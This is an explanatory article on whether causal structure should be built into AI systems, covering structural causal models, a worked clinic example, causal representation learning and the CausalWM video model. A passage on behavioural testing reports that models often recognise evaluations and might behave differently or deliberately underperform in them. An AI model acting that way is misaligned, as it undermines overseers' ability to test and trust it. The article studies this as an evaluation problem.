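# Causal structure and the building of verifiable, efficient artificial general intelligence

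## Causal models, verification and efficiency: the ideas needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, in any field. Many researchers who hope to build one think it will need a world model, an internal model it can use to predict what follows from a situation or an action. The idea is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out several actions in the model and carry out only the best. A causal world model must meet a stricter standard, correctly predicting what would happen if someone intervened to change something, as well as which things tend to occur together.

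The main dispute is whether designers must build causal structure into AI systems. Researchers such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), argue that they must, through the architecture, the training objective or an attached module, because observational data cannot determine what an action would do. Other researchers expect a general-purpose network to learn a causal model on its own from enough varied data. In 2025, Quanta Magazine attributed a bet of this sort to Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

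Those who favour building causal structure into an AI system argue that it would make the system not only more capable but also verifiable, meaning that people could check what it is doing, and efficient, meaning that it would need fewer resources. Each term covers several distinct properties, and a causal model may provide one of these without the others. A hypothetical clinic illustrates the differences.

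### Structural causal models

Half of the clinic's patients are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Of the severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without. Of the mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 70% without.

A structural causal model of this clinic has three variables: severity (Z), treatment (X) and recovery (Y). Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and a random term, which represents everything the model leaves out. The three random terms are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A patient is severe if the first is below 0.5. A severe patient gets the treatment if the second is below 0.8, and a mild patient if it is below 0.2. The patient recovers if the third is below the recovery rate for that combination of severity and treatment, which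 is 0.5 for a severe patient who had the treatment. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so arrows run from severity to both treatment and recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate whether or not either affects the other.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a causal model more generally and lets two mechanisms share a random term, which represents an unmeasured confounder. It also assumes that each mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on it, and nearly everything below depends on that assumption.

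### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, called the ladder of causation. Association is the lowest level and includes questions such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Intervention is the second and includes questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Counterfactuals are the highest level and concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, I can ask whether it would have gone away without the aspirin.

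The clinic's records answer questions of association. For every 1,000 patients they show the following.

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 280 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The treatment raises recovery by 20 points among both severe and mild patients. It looks slightly harmful in the bottom row's totals because four in five treated patients are severe, compared with one in five untreated patients.

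Suppose the clinic treats everybody, written do(X = 1), where X is 1 for treatment and 0 for none. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines an intervention as replacing the mechanism of the chosen variable and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Here, a constant replaces the rule by which doctors chose whom to treat, so the arrow from severity to treatment disappears from the graph. Half of the patients are still severe, since treatment does not cause severity in this model, and each kind of patient still responds to treatment as before. So 250 of the 500 severe patients and 450 of the 500 mild patients recover, which makes 700 in 1,000, or 70%. If the clinic treats nobody, 150 severe and 350 mild patients recover, or 50%.

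Both results are instances of the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The formula averages the recovery rates of the severity groups, weighting each group by its share of all patients. With treatment that is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, and without it 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50. The observed rates average the same recovery rates, but weight each group by its share of the treated or untreated patients, P(Z = z | X = x). That gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58 for the treated and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 for the untreated. The formula works here because severity is the only direct cause of treatment and the clinic recorded it. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives the general version, which averages over all the direct causes of the treatment and so requires measurements of all of them.

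The error can also go in the other direction, making a harmful drug look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, even though 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. This happens because some patients have a natural resistance to the disease, which helps them survive and also tends to produce the symptom for which doctors prescribe the drug.

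This arithmetic does not show that the graph is right. Suppose the arrow between severity and treatment pointed the other way, so that treatment came first and made some patients severe. Nothing would then confound treatment and recovery, so the observed rates would be the causal ones, 58% for treating everybody and 62% for treating nobody. The same table therefore supports a gain of 20 points or a loss of 4, depending on the direction of one arrow. Pearl uses a graph of this shape to show that when all three variables are joined, the graph has no testable implications, so data on those variables can neither support nor refute it. A graph with missing arrows can be tested, because each missing arrow implies that two variables will be independent, perhaps once others are held fixed, and data can contradict that. For the clinic, the arrow's direction has to be settled by knowledge from outside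 the table, for instance that doctors graded severity before they prescribed anything. Such dependence on outside knowledge is normal, since Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, the answers at one level of the ladder do not determine those at higher levels.

Questions at the top level are harder because the answer must account for what the outcome revealed about the individual case. For example, we might ask whether a severe patient who was not treated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. In the model above, a severe patient without treatment recovers if the third random number is below 0.3, so this patient's number lies between 0.3 and 1. With treatment and the same random number, the patient would recover if the number were below 0.5. The range from 0.3 to 0.5 makes up 0.2 of the remaining 0.7, so the probability is 2/7, or about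 29%. This is lower than the 50% recovery rate for severe patients under treatment because we already know that this patient's number is not below 0.3.

A different mechanism gives a different answer from the same data. In this one, severe patients recover with treatment when the number is 0.5 or above and, as before, without treatment when it is below 0.3. The recovery rates are still 50% and 30%, so no trial of the treatment could distinguish the two models, yet this patient's chance is now 5/7, or about 71%. This figure and the earlier one are the extremes, and even a perfect randomised trial could not narrow the range between them, because nobody can go back and give the same patient the other treatment. Pearl notes that courts routinely ask this kind of question when they decide whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act.

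### How developers train a large language model

People now apply these ideas mostly to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers first train the network to predict text, mostly from the internet. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts its billions of numerical parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of the behaviour they want. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. In some of these tasks the model uses tools: it writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result comes back as more text. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out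 that next-token prediction was never meant for learning how environments behave, but that learning to predict text may produce an implicit world model because the text is full of actions and their consequences. In the ladder's terms, the text-prediction stage involves only observation, though much of the text consists of people's reports of what they did, while a model that uses tools is itself intervening.

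### Two senses of verifiability

Verifying a system, in the strict sense, means showing by proof or exhaustive checking that it meets a stated requirement, called the specification. What the proof is about matters a good deal.

Verification may apply to a plan. Say an AI proposes that the clinic treat everybody, and the specification demands that at least 65% of patients recover. The person checking needs the plan, the specification and a model of the clinic, but no access to the inside of the AI. The model predicts that 70% will recover, so the plan passes. The weak point is the model. If the treatment actually makes some patients severe, the plan still passes, but only 58% of patients recover. An explicit graph can help expose such an error. Pearl argues for graphs partly for their transparency, since they show the assumptions in a form an analyst can judge. A doctor who knows nothing about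 AI can say whether the arrow from severity to treatment points the right way.

A proof may also be about the computation inside a trained network. For example, a network trained on the clinic's records to recommend treatments may have learned the effect of the treatment within each severity group, in which case it will recommend treating everyone. Or it may have learned the doctors' habit of treating severe cases. Either way it would recommend treating every severe patient, so a test on severe patients could not distinguish the two possibilities, but examining the inside of the network might. An investigator would try to show that certain parts of the network play the roles of the variables in a simpler causal model, so that altering one of those parts changes the output as the simpler model predicts. This relation is called causal abstraction. Success would establish what the network computes,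 but not whether the clinic works that way. Conversely, a plan can pass its check even if nobody understands the network that produced it.

In behavioural testing, developers put an AI system through sample situations and record what it does. This requires no model of the world and no access to the network's internals. From the results, developers infer statistically how the system will behave in use. That inference fails if the system can tell tests from actual use and behaves differently in each.

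Recent models very often consider whether they are being evaluated. The most striking figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. In one AISI test, according to the report, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening.

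A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs of awareness, and linked them to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the company published little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, and that without this information nobody can correct the test results for it. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that awareness could weaken behavioural evaluations and that a model might deliberately underperform in them,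 according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

A developer who runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided the tests resemble real use. In the worst case, only the 40 runs in which the model never considered that it might be under evaluation resemble real use, and the 95% upper limit rises to about 7%. The situation is probably better than that, because the model may behave just as well when it suspects nothing, and may have the same suspicions in real use. Checking a plan against a world model avoids this problem because the check doesn't depend on what the AI suspected when it wrote the plan. Inspecting the network doesn't remove the problem, but it offers a way to find the suspicion and trace what it changes.

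### Three senses of efficiency

A model can be efficient because it is short. Researchers measure this by description length, the number of bits needed to state the model and then the data given the model. In *Turing Award Winner*, an interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl recalls that AI researchers once dismissed probability because the textbook version required a table with an entry for every combination of events, and such tables grow exponentially. For 30 yes-or-no variables, the table needs about 1.07 billion numbers (2^30 − 1). If no variable has more than three direct causes, a graph with a small table for each variable needs at most 30 × 8 = 240. The graph needs fewer numbers because some arrows are missing. The clinic's graph has none missing, so it needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 numbers, as many as the full table for three variables. Pearl found this reduction in graphs of independence,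 before he turned to causation, so how much of it depends on causal structure is a separate question.

Efficiency can also mean learning from fewer samples, either from scratch or after a distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which a system trained and those in which it works. Pearl's example is a program that diagnoses faults in cars. When a new model has its charger in a different place, the programmer can change that one component and keep the rest, as long as the program's knowledge runs from causes to effects. The same applies to a second clinic where 80% of the patients are severe and everything else is as before. Someone with the causal model needs to re-estimate only the share of severe patients, which they can do by counting arrivals, without waiting to see who recovers. The adjustment formula then gives 58% recovery with treatment and 38% without, the same gain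 of 20 points. Someone who had learned only the association between treatment and recovery would find that it had changed sign, since 52% of the treated patients now recover and 50% of the untreated. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who work on causal approaches to AI safety, claim more generally that agents adapt to a changed environment much more easily if they have a causal model of it. The advantage shrinks as more mechanisms change at once. If the second clinic also used a different drug, the old recovery rates under treatment would be useless.

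Efficiency also depends on computation, the number of operations it takes to train a model or get an answer from it. A model with a short description can still be slow to use. To answer a question, the basic procedure given by Bareinboim and colleagues goes through every setting of the background variables and adds up the probabilities of those that fit. With 30 yes-or-no background variables, that means over a billion settings, however short the list of mechanisms. Better algorithms can often, but not always, avoid most of this work. A large neural network, by contrast, has an enormous description, but the work for each token it produces is predictable. Learning can involve a similar trade-off, because a learner that uses few samples may need a lot of computation to compare the graphs that could have produced them. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about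 4 × 10^18.

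## The case for building causal structure into the learner

Much of the case for building in causal structure comes from three lines of work. Judea Pearl has argued since the 1990s that a machine that acts needs a notation for cause and effect, which algebra and probability do not provide. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) ask how a network could find causal variables in raw data such as images. Biwei Huang, who studies causal discovery at UC San Diego, founded Aether AI to build causal world models for robots.

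1. An agent that acts well needs answers about interventions, which correlations alone do not supply.
2. The world consists of mechanisms that can change separately.
3. A learner that represents those mechanisms separately can keep the ones that have not changed when it meets a new situation.
4. If the learner's variables are explicit, people can inspect them.
5. Training a network to predict does not reliably produce such a representation.

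Designers should therefore build causal structure into the learner. Someone who expects causal understanding to emerge from scale could accept all of this argument except the claim about predictive training, which is what most of the dispute is about. The point about reuse is an argument for efficiency, and the point about inspection is one for verifiability.

A designer can build in causal structure without writing down the facts by hand, by fixing only the form of the model, variables joined by arrows, and leaving the learner to find out what the variables and arrows are. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a 1996 lecture, Pearl (2009) separates two questions about a robot: how it should acquire causal information by interacting with its surroundings, and how it should use causal information its programmer supplies.

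### Why equations are not enough for a robot

Pearl uses a barometer to show that an equation doesn't specify what causes what. Over the barometer's working range, its reading is proportional to the air pressure, so reading = k × pressure, which can be rearranged as pressure = reading / k. Pearl told The Peterman Post that a robot with only the equation might conclude that adjusting the barometer will change tomorrow's weather. Similarly, people say that force causes acceleration, and that the ratio f/a helps them determine the mass without causing it, but Newton's f = ma doesn't show this difference.

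Pearl's remedy is to write each causal relationship as a programming-style assignment, which copies a value in one direction only. For a barometer, `reading := k × pressure` means that the pressure sets the reading. Pushing the needle by hand replaces this assignment with a constant but doesn't change the one that sets the pressure, so the model predicts no change in the weather.

Statistical dependence is symmetric. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine a web shop that recommends a laptop to Alice, who is looking for a laptop rucksack. The shop can learn exactly as much about rucksack purchases from laptop purchases as the reverse, so it cannot use this measure of dependence to decide which product to recommend to whom. But people want the rucksack because they own a laptop, so Alice probably already has a laptop. Recommending something is an intervention, and so is every movement a robot makes.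 The Next Web's *The bet against bigger models* gives this as Aether AI's reason for starting with robots, whose errors show up immediately as dropped objects and failed tasks.

### Mechanisms that change separately

Schölkopf and colleagues call the claim about separate mechanisms the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of separate mechanisms. Changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves can still be strongly correlated.

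Their example is a set of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Higher altitude lowers temperature in much the same way in both countries, but the countries have different shares of high stations. With invented figures, the data might look like this.

| | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that are high | 30% | 60% |
| High stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% |
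| Stations that are cold | 41% | 62% |
| Cold stations that are high | 66% | 87% |
| Warm stations that are high | 5% | 16% |

The top three rows describe the data from cause to effect, and only one of them differs between the countries. The bottom three contain the same information from effect to cause, and all three differ. A learner that had stored the top rows in Austria would need to re-estimate only one number in Switzerland, while one that had stored the bottom rows would need to re-estimate all three.

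The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis generalises from such cases. Any change in the data must come from a change in at least one mechanism, and according to the hypothesis, a small change usually comes from only a few. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. In a causal model, the intervention affects the finger's position and the cube falls by the same rule as before, but in the camera image many pixels change. Dimming the lights may change all of them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) restates both the principle and the hypothesis in nearly the same words.

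If the hypothesis holds, a learner can reuse most of what it knows. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a visual system should have one component that compensates for brightness, instead of a separate face recogniser for every kind of lighting. How much data this reuse saves is an empirical question. The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands, because a defender can call any change that disturbs many mechanisms a large one. Testing it requires a way to measure the size of a change without counting the mechanisms involved. The hypothesis also could hold only for suitable variables, such as the positions of fingers and cubes, which a camera does not supply.

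### Why prediction might not find the mechanisms

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues from principle that observations alone may not be enough to determine what an action would do. The clinic's records, for example, fitted two graphs that gave opposite answers about the treatment. A larger network does not help, because the missing information is not in the data.

Schölkopf and colleagues add examples of networks that do well on test data resembling their training data but fail on other data. A vision system that normally recognises an object can miss it against a background where it seldom appeared in the training images. Their examples are from 2021 or earlier, and larger models have since improved a great deal.

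Thomas's argument is sound, but it shows only that observation gives no guarantee, not that predictive training will fail in any particular case. It also doesn't apply directly to a learner whose data include deliberate actions and their results. For example, a video of a robot arm stored with the commands that moved it is partly a record of interventions.

### How causal representation learning works

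Pearl's methods start from named variables such as severity and treatment. But a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, none of which is the position of a cube. Causal representation learning tries to recover a few causal variables, and the arrows between them, from such data. Schölkopf and colleagues set out a general design with three parts, illustrated here with the example of a camera pointed at a finger and a cube.

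An encoder, a neural network, compresses the image into a short list of numbers, one for each causal variable. These numbers serve as the random terms in a structural causal model. The middle part computes each variable from its direct causes and its random term. If the designers know the graph, they can wire the network to match it, so that the finger's position feeds into the cube's and not the other way round. A decoder then turns the variables back into an image. Training adjusts all the parts until the redrawn image matches the original.

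A network can learn to reproduce images without finding the right variables. Suppose the finger's position along the table is a single number, a, and the cube's is b. A network that stored a + b and a − b could redraw every image perfectly, because those two numbers determine both positions. Infinitely many other encodings would work equally well.

Training across several environments can rule out some of these encodings. The researchers might record scenes in which someone moves only the finger, moves only the cube, or switches on a lamp. Moving only the finger changes both numbers in an encoding that uses a + b and a − b, but only one number in an encoding by position. A training objective that rewards sparse changes will therefore score the encoding by position higher. Different places, periods or camera views may also serve as environments, without planned experiments. But the data must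 contain the relevant changes. If the finger and the cube always moved together, nothing in the data would lead the network to separate them. Theorists studying this problem, called identifiability, have worked out conditions under which the data and stated assumptions determine the variables.

Many earlier methods looked for factors that vary independently, which assumes a graph with no arrows. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for a knife and fork, which usually appear together but which a robot may need to treat separately. They also admit that designers often don't know the graph. The network may then learn the middle part and the decoder as one block, so the graph is no longer separate from the decoder. A person could still read off the variables, if they were the right ones, but not how they affect one another.

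### CausalWM

Xu, Liang and colleagues, including Huang, apply some of these ideas on a large scale in *CausalWM* (2026). They object that most video models for robots predict future frames directly from the present scene and a command, which leaves it unclear whether the model has captured the variables that matter or found a shortcut. Their 16-billion-parameter model makes two intermediate predictions before predicting the frames.

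Given a camera view and an instruction, it first predicts optical flow, the direction and speed at which each part of the picture will move. It then predicts pointmaps, which give each pixel a position in three-dimensional space, and finally generates the frames. The network produces each output by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, as most image generators do. It holds the finished flow fixed while it produces the pointmaps, and holds both fixed while it produces the frames. A mask inside the network prevents information from passing from later outputs to earlier ones.

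Xu and colleagues collected about 31,000 hours of video of people and robots handling objects and kept about 20,000. They first trained the network to generate video. Next they taught it the intermediate steps by choosing flow, pointmaps or frames at random and training the network to produce that output from the correct versions of the earlier outputs. Existing programs extracted the correct flow and geometry, so nobody had to label the videos by hand. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward videos that were physically consistent, coherent over time, visually good and faithful to the task.

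CausalWM is causal in a looser sense than a structural causal model. Optical flow, the apparent motion in the picture, results from the shapes of objects and from how they and the camera move, so an arrow from flow to geometry does not describe how the world works. Xu and colleagues say they fix a few physically meaningful variables and impose an order on them, rather than trying to identify unknown causal factors from data.

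CausalWM scored well on two benchmarks, but only narrowly ahead of its rivals. On TriWorldBench, which tests predictions of what a robot's three cameras will see, it ranked first of 36 models in September 2026 with 66.04 points, against 65.66 for the runner-up. The version tested there received a rendered video of the planned movements as its intermediate step, so it did not have to work out the robot's motion. On the robot section of PAI-Bench, where another AI model answers questions about the generated videos, CausalWM scored 89.9 and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super scored 89.7. Xu and colleagues had reworded the prompts for CausalWM to resemble its training captions. CausalWM led by 94.8 to 90.6 on spatial relationships but trailed by 83.9 to 86.6 on the order of events, where a causal design might be expected to help most.

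Its largest reported gain is in computation. With one noise-removal step per output, the model scored 88.84 and took 14.8 seconds per video, compared with 86.54 and 76.4 seconds with 20 steps. Xu and colleagues think the explicit motion and geometry leave less for later steps to do. That is plausible, but they report no scores for the same model without the flow and pointmaps, so neither the speed nor the benchmark results can be credited to the causal ordering.

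The design does let an engineer inspect the predicted flow and see that the gripper is going to miss a bottle before the model generates any frames. But the engineer cannot assume that the frames will follow the flow, because they also depend directly on the starting view and the instruction. Checking this would require altering the flow and seeing whether the frames change to match. Xu and colleagues come close to this check in one TriWorldBench example, where the generated arms follow the motion in the rendered video, after training on such videos.

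### Who chooses the variables

A causal model needs well-chosen variables. If the clinic's records used one word, "treatment", for two drugs, one that helps and one that harms, we couldn't say what would happen if the clinic treated everybody, because it would depend on the drug. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that it is hard to say in general when such coarse variables support well-defined interventions. They write that the right level of detail depends on the tasks of interest and on the data, including which interventions are possible. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, likewise define a causal world model by the tasks it is meant to support.

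Choosing the variables in advance is reasonable for a robot that loads dishwashers, but awkward for artificial general intelligence, which by definition has no short list of tasks. CausalWM uses flow and geometry, which don't directly show whether a bottle is full or a surface is slippery, and Xu and colleagues list the predefined variables among the model's limitations. Thomas argues that a general intelligence must be able to introduce and remove variables itself. On this view, a fixed causal vocabulary and a language model's fixed architecture are both handicaps.

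LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, would let the network choose its own variables. *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), discusses systems that learn an abstract representation and discard whatever they cannot predict. The approach follows physics, where the gas law predicts pressure from temperature without tracking the position of every molecule. LeCun also wants a world model to take an action as input and predict the next state, and he describes this as a causal model, so his disagreement with Schölkopf and Huang is partly about method. But predictability alone is a poor guide to which variables an agent can usefully act on. A barometer reading predicts the weather well, for example, but changing the reading does not change the weather. A network trained on actions would learn this only if its data included someone altering a barometer's reading.

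### Scale and wrong assumptions

Methods that try to discover the variables have struggled even with small systems. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested such methods on images from a tunnel with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Five settings determine each image: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of two polarising filters. A network trained on the true settings could recover all five from the images, so the images contained enough information. Three causal representation learning methods were trained without the true settings, and none recovered them consistently.

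One of the three methods uses data from interventions and received 10,000 images from each of six environments. It scored 0.89 on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones, where 1 is perfect recovery. The method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but a real lamp flickers and a real camera adds noise. Another method recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when it also received sensor readings that were almost identical to the angles. The third, which learns from sequences over time, did badly on both real and simulated data. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that the last two would have succeeded with different network designs or more data.

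CausalWM handles far more complicated scenes by giving up the search for variables. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) keeps part of that search. It specifies three kinds of factor in advance (entities, their dynamics and the relations between them), and its network infers these from its own predictions of future states. The system improved accuracy by 16.8% over V-JEPA 2, the model it builds on, on questions about the CLEVRER videos of colliding objects. So causal structure can work at scale when people supply much of it. None of this work has yet shown a network discovering the causal variables of a complicated scene unaided.

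People who supply the causal structure can get it wrong. Pearl told The Peterman Post that the graph should come from judgments people are willing to defend, such as that a rooster's crow does not cause the sunrise. A few such judgments can greatly reduce computation. When the interviewer asked what happens if the intuition is wrong, Pearl agreed that this was a problem and said that language models have it too, since they summarise the judgments people have put on the internet.

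The damage from an error in the causal structure depends on how strictly the designers impose that structure. If they leave out an arrow from a wet floor to a robot's grip on it, and the architecture allows no other route, the robot can fall repeatedly without learning why. A general-purpose network might learn the connection from the same falls. Defenders of explicit structure can reply that an engineer reading the graph will notice the missing arrow and can add it, while a mistaken association in a large network may be hard to find.

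Designers can also treat the structure as a preference that enough data will override. CausalWM is similarly flexible. It can draw on the starting view as well as the predicted flow when it generates frames, so an error in the flow need not ruin them. But this also means that an inspector cannot tell from a flow that looks right how the network arrived at the frames.

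## The case for letting causal understanding emerge from scale

People who expect causal understanding to emerge from scale mostly agree that an intelligent system needs it. They think a general-purpose network will acquire it from enough varied data and computation, and that designers who supply it by hand will fall behind. Their case combines four premises from different people, and no single author makes all of it.

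1. Text contains more than a record of which things happen together, because people write down experiments, explanations and their thoughts about what would have happened otherwise. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likened training text to the whole world as people have projected it onto text.
2. A network predicts varied text better if it captures the processes that produced the text. Sutskever holds this too, according to Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*.
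3. Models no longer only read. They can run code, operate computers and observe the results, as Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, emphasise.
4. General methods that exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in. This is the thesis of Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*.

If all four hold, a developer who wants causal understanding should work on data, environments and computation rather than on causal architecture.

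The people who argue for these premises disagree about them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds the last two but rejects the second for language models. In *Richard Sutton*, another interview with Patel, he argues that such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replies that imitating people gets a model some right answers, which gives it a reasonable starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepts that this isn't a bad way to start in principle, but he expects developers to become attached to the human knowledge and lose to systems that learn from experience alone. The case therefore has two versions, one based on learning from text and the other on learning from action, and one could fail even if the other holds.

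### Prediction loss as a code length

Sutskever argued for the second premise in a 2023 lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in the LessWrong post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. His argument starts from the fact that any program that predicts data can also compress it.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among all the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that part in the same way for the following token. After three tokens the remaining interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and it takes about six binary digits to specify a point inside it. Anyone with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the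 text. The three tokens cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, and in general

code length ≈ Σ_i −log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where x_i is the i-th token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that developers minimise exactly this quantity when they train a language model to predict text.

Sutskever then imagines compressing two large files together. A good enough compressor uses no more bits for the pair than for the two files separately, and any bits it saves reflect structure the files share. This would explain why training on a lot of unlabelled text helps with a task that nobody trained the network to do. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. No algorithm can do this in general, but Sutskever suggests that training a large network is a kind of search over programs, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal.

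The shortest program for the world's text need not contain the world's causes, as the clinic's records show. One record describes a severe patient who was treated and recovered. If severity comes first in the model, half the patients are severe, 80% of those are treated and half of those recover, so the record's probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If treatment comes first, half the patients are treated, 80% of those are severe and half of those recover, which also gives 0.2. The record takes 2.3 bits to encode either way. Every other record also has the same probability under both models, so the two graphs have the same prediction loss, even though they imply opposite conclusions about the treatment.

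More varied data can help. Suppose the network reads records from many clinics that differ only in their share of severe patients. As with the weather stations, a learner must estimate one number at each new clinic if its arrow points the right way, and three if the arrow is reversed. By a standard approximation, estimating each number from 1,000 records adds about 5 bits to the length of the encoded records, because the early predictions are poorer. The right arrow therefore saves roughly 10 bits per clinic, which is less than half of 1% of the 2,600 or so bits needed to encode the records. A network could also achieve this saving by learning how the three numbers vary together, without representing an arrow internally.

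Networks can learn surprisingly general forms of compression. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed small patches of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which was designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, reached 30.3%. But these figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9%, or to 1,409% when its 14 gigabytes of parameters were included. A low loss therefore implies a short description of model and data together only when there is so much data that the parameters add little to the total.

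A low loss on one kind of data also doesn't ensure a low loss on another. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. Sutskever says in the lecture that the mathematical guarantee for ordinary supervised learning, which uses examples labeled by people, requires the training and test data to come from the same distribution. An intervention breaks that condition. If the clinic starts treating everybody, its new patients no longer resemble those in the old records, and a model that compresses the old records perfectly may still be wrong about what happens next. Whether text describes enough interventions to make up for this is a separate question.

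### Learning which words make a difference

Language models often continue a text as if they had grasped what causes what. Pietsch, a philosopher of science, tries to explain why the structure they learn would be causal. The two standard frameworks are of little help, because training a language model involves neither Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions nor the potential-outcomes method of Neyman and Rubin, which compares what happened to a patient with what would have happened under the other treatment.

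Pietsch argues that training amounts to a much older procedure, the method of difference. To find out which switch controls which light in an unfamiliar room, you flip one switch and leave the others alone. If a light changes, the switch is relevant to that light, and if nothing changes, the switch is irrelevant, at least with the others set as they are.

In a language model, the tokens so far correspond to the switches and the next token to the light. One of Pietsch's examples is the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". Replacing "word" with "token" leaves the ending the same, but replacing "German" with "French" changes it to "chien", and replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze". A network that ignored the name of the language would make the same prediction for the German and French sentences about dogs, and would get at least one of them wrong. That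 raises its loss, so training pushes the network towards using the words that affect the ending. Pietsch thinks this is also why developers want text from many different contexts and delete duplicates, since a repeated sentence adds no new comparison.

By the same reasoning, training is supposed to stop a network from relying on spurious correlations. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and the street is wet 95% of the time when people are wearing raincoats. A network that relies even slightly on raincoats to predict a wet street will make some errors it could avoid by relying on rain alone, so training should teach it to ignore raincoats.

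This works only if the text mentions the rain. If it doesn't, raincoats are the best predictor available, and training rewards the model for using them. Pietsch recognises the general requirement of homogeneity, which means that nothing relevant may vary except the circumstance under examination. For language models, Pietsch takes this to mean that the preceding tokens must determine at least the probabilities of the next one. Meeting that condition is enough for prediction but not for choosing an action. If the clinic had never recorded severity, the recovery rates in its files would still look stable, and a doctor who relied on them would withhold a treatment that works. The method of difference therefore doesn't avoid the problem of confounding.

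The example also runs from cause to effect, but text can mention either first. When a story mentions the wet street before the rain, a network lowers its loss by using the street to predict the rain. The word "wet" then makes a difference to the prediction, even though hosing down the street doesn't cause rain. Pietsch accepts that the method doesn't separate causal links from definitional ones either, and regards this as an advantage for modelling language, where the same sentence can often be read both ways. But an agent needs to tell causal links from definitional ones when it decides what to do.

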